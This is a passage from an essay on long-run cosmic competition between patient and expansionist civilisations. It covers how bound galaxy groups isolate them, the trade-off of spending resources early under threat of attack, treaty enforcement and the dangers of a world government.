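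Cosmic expansion limits how much a bubble can destroy. A bubble that started today could reach at most the 20 billion galaxies of the affectable universe. One that started 10 billion years from now could reach about a fifth as many, and one that started after the bound groups had lost contact would destroy only its own group.

### Who shares a bound group

Once cosmic expansion has separated the bound groups, no weapon can cross from one to another, but galaxies within a group stay in range of each other permanently. Andromeda and the Milky Way, which are about as far apart as the galaxies in Millidge's war, belong to the same group. The end of contact between groups would therefore protect a patient agent only if it had a group to itself or shared one with neighbours it could trust.

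The number of mixed groups depends on how the civilisations expanded. Suppose two civilisations spread from different places and met along a flat border through the middle of the affectable universe. If bound groups are about 10 million light years across, only about one galaxy in 2,200 would be close enough to the border to be in a mixed group. Almost every patient settlement would then be safe once its group was isolated.

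Territory could be much more mixed if the rivals came from the same planet. If they raced to the same galaxies and each had an even chance of winning each one, the chance that a single side would get all 55 galaxies of a group like ours would be about 1 in 18 million billion. The patient agent would hold about half the galaxies and have an expander in a neighboring galaxy almost everywhere. But the first probes to reach a group might settle all of it before a rival arrived, which would leave fewer mixed groups.

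The two sides could also exchange galaxies so that each group had only one owner, provided they did it while they could still travel between groups. An expander that cared only about how many galaxies it held would lose nothing by exchanging one for another, and it might accept if the patient agent offered a few extra. An expander that wanted to keep conquering its neighbours would refuse, because the exchange would leave it with nobody to attack.

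In the defence model, an agent's survival also depends on its share of each group. A patient agent might hold half of all galaxies but only one of the 55 in a particular group. Once the groups are isolated, nobody outside can help defend that galaxy, so the agent's share for defence is under 2 per cent. It would survive there only if *k* were below about 0.02.

### Spending early under threat

An attacker can seize matter and energy, but it can't take away happy lives that people have already lived. A patient agent that fears attack therefore has a reason to use its resources early. If it uses them before growth ends, it gives up territory, and if it uses them quickly afterward, it gives up whatever it could have gained by computing slowly or by waiting for the universe to cool, if cooling helps at all.

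Shulman accepted part of this in reply to the critic who doubted that settlers could defend what they had captured. He thought the need for defence might upset very long-term plans, such as drawing energy from a star system over trillions of years to use it at lower temperatures. But settlers could at least quickly use their resources for computation. He also noted that stars are far apart. On this view, the threat of attack reduces what settlers can get from each galaxy, but not to nothing.

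The reduction depends on the risk of attack. Suppose there is a constant chance *h* each year that an attacker takes everything the agent has left. Since the number of computing steps grows as the square root of the time taken, an agent that computes at a steady speed should spread its supply of negentropy over about 1.26/*h* years, or about 1.3 billion years if the yearly risk is one in a billion. If the risk were a hundred times higher, the agent should use its supply in a hundredth of the time and would expect to do a tenth as much computing.

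Converting galaxies quickly can make an attack more likely, because the agent can't fight with resources it has already spent. It could reduce this danger by converting its most exposed galaxies first and keeping its weapons until last. But an agent that can't convert a galaxy quickly has to defend it for much longer. For example, an agent that relies on starlight has to wait for its stars to burn out, which takes trillions of years for the smallest ones.

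### Can agents agree to stop?

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each stop competition from deciding the future: a strong defensive advantage, a world government, or strong coordination among many parties. Assadi mentions Shulman's strategy as a way to use a defensive advantage. Some hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them. The sea protected them only until navigation improved, but cosmic expansion would permanently protect an isolated group from outsiders.

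Agents that want something from their resources could all gain by a treaty, because any war would destroy some of what they were fighting over. They might still fail to make one if they couldn't trust each other to keep it. In Assadi's example, two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources accordingly, but the stronger country might use its larger share to demand more.

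In the defence model, a patient agent could lose almost all its galaxies by trying to appease a pure expander. Suppose each side holds half the galaxies, *k* is 0.1, and the patient agent avoids war by giving the expander as much as it would otherwise have used for defence. It first gives up a tenth of its half. Each transfer lets the expander make a bigger threat, so the next one is a tenth larger. After seven transfers, the expander holds 97 per cent of all galaxies. If the patient agent had fought at the start, it would have kept 90 per cent of its half.

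Better ways to make binding promises could solve this problem. Assadi suggests that the parties could deposit something valuable that they would lose if they broke the treaty, or jointly build robots ("treaty bots") to enforce it. MacAskill similarly suggests that both sides could design their military and police AI systems to obey the treaty and let each other check that they have done so.

Joint engineering also gives each side a chance to cheat. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants had to write innocent-looking code for inspecting nuclear weapons. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a real weapon, so a country could get credit for dismantling bombs it had kept. It is unclear whether more advanced technology would help honest parties more than cheats.

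An expander that valued fighting or using up resources would not join even a perfectly enforced agreement, so the others would have to defend themselves against it or prevent it from arising.

The time for making such agreements may be short. Hanson argues that a central power can punish deviant colonists only while its own region is still growing or innovating quickly enough to send stronger forces after them. Once its growth slows, distant colonists can act as they like. The first probes would therefore have to carry any treaty for the whole affectable universe, along with the means to enforce it, and the treaty and its enforcement would have to survive copying for as long as the patient agent's goal does.

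### The dangers of ending competition by force

A world government could settle the competition before anyone left by refusing to launch pure expanders and deciding who got which galaxies. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could let a single dominant power enforce a constitution indefinitely. The constitution's terms would then matter a great deal, because defence dominance would preserve the first division of the galaxies whether it was fair or not. If the government let settlers keep whatever galaxies they reached first, whoever was most powerful when settlement began could stay so permanently.

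Such a government might also be terrible, and a patient agent could lose its future to its own government before it met any expander. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who warned that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind, because it would have no rivals. Its leaders would never see a better way of life elsewhere. MacAskill adds that the people most likely to become dictators are more likely than others to be cruel, and that a dictator would face little pressure to listen to opposing moral views.

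An audience member at Carlsmith's talk proposed a much narrower rule: agents could have any values as long as they weren't locusts. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if locusts were the only problem, but said that other values might have competitive advantages too. Carlsmith also doubts that the rule would be easy to enforce, because selection happens at many levels at once and it would take great foresight to stop new values from emerging through conflict, accident or gradual change. Carlsmith compares the attempt to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him.

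A government that kept its people from becoming competitive could also leave them helpless against outsiders. When asked about this, Carlsmith accepted that they would either lose to a fully grown civilisation of power-maximisers or have to enter a wasteful arms race with it.

How much control is worth accepting depends partly on how bad an expander's universe would be. Carlsmith thinks it could be very bad, but not necessarily empty of consciousness. Expanders would need intelligence to build spaceships and fight rivals, and if any sufficiently intelligent, self-aware agent is conscious, their universe would contain a great deal of consciousness, some of which might be suffering.

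The case for preventing expanders from arising also depends on *k*. If *k* were 0.01 and the two sides held equal shares, a patient agent would lose only 1 per cent of its resources defending itself against an expander that attacked with everything. Avoiding that loss would hardly justify the risk of a permanent tyranny. If *k* were close to 1, a patient agent could lose everything, and the case for prevention would be much stronger. But a government would have to decide before the probes left, when *k* would still be a guess because nobody had ever fought a war between galaxies.
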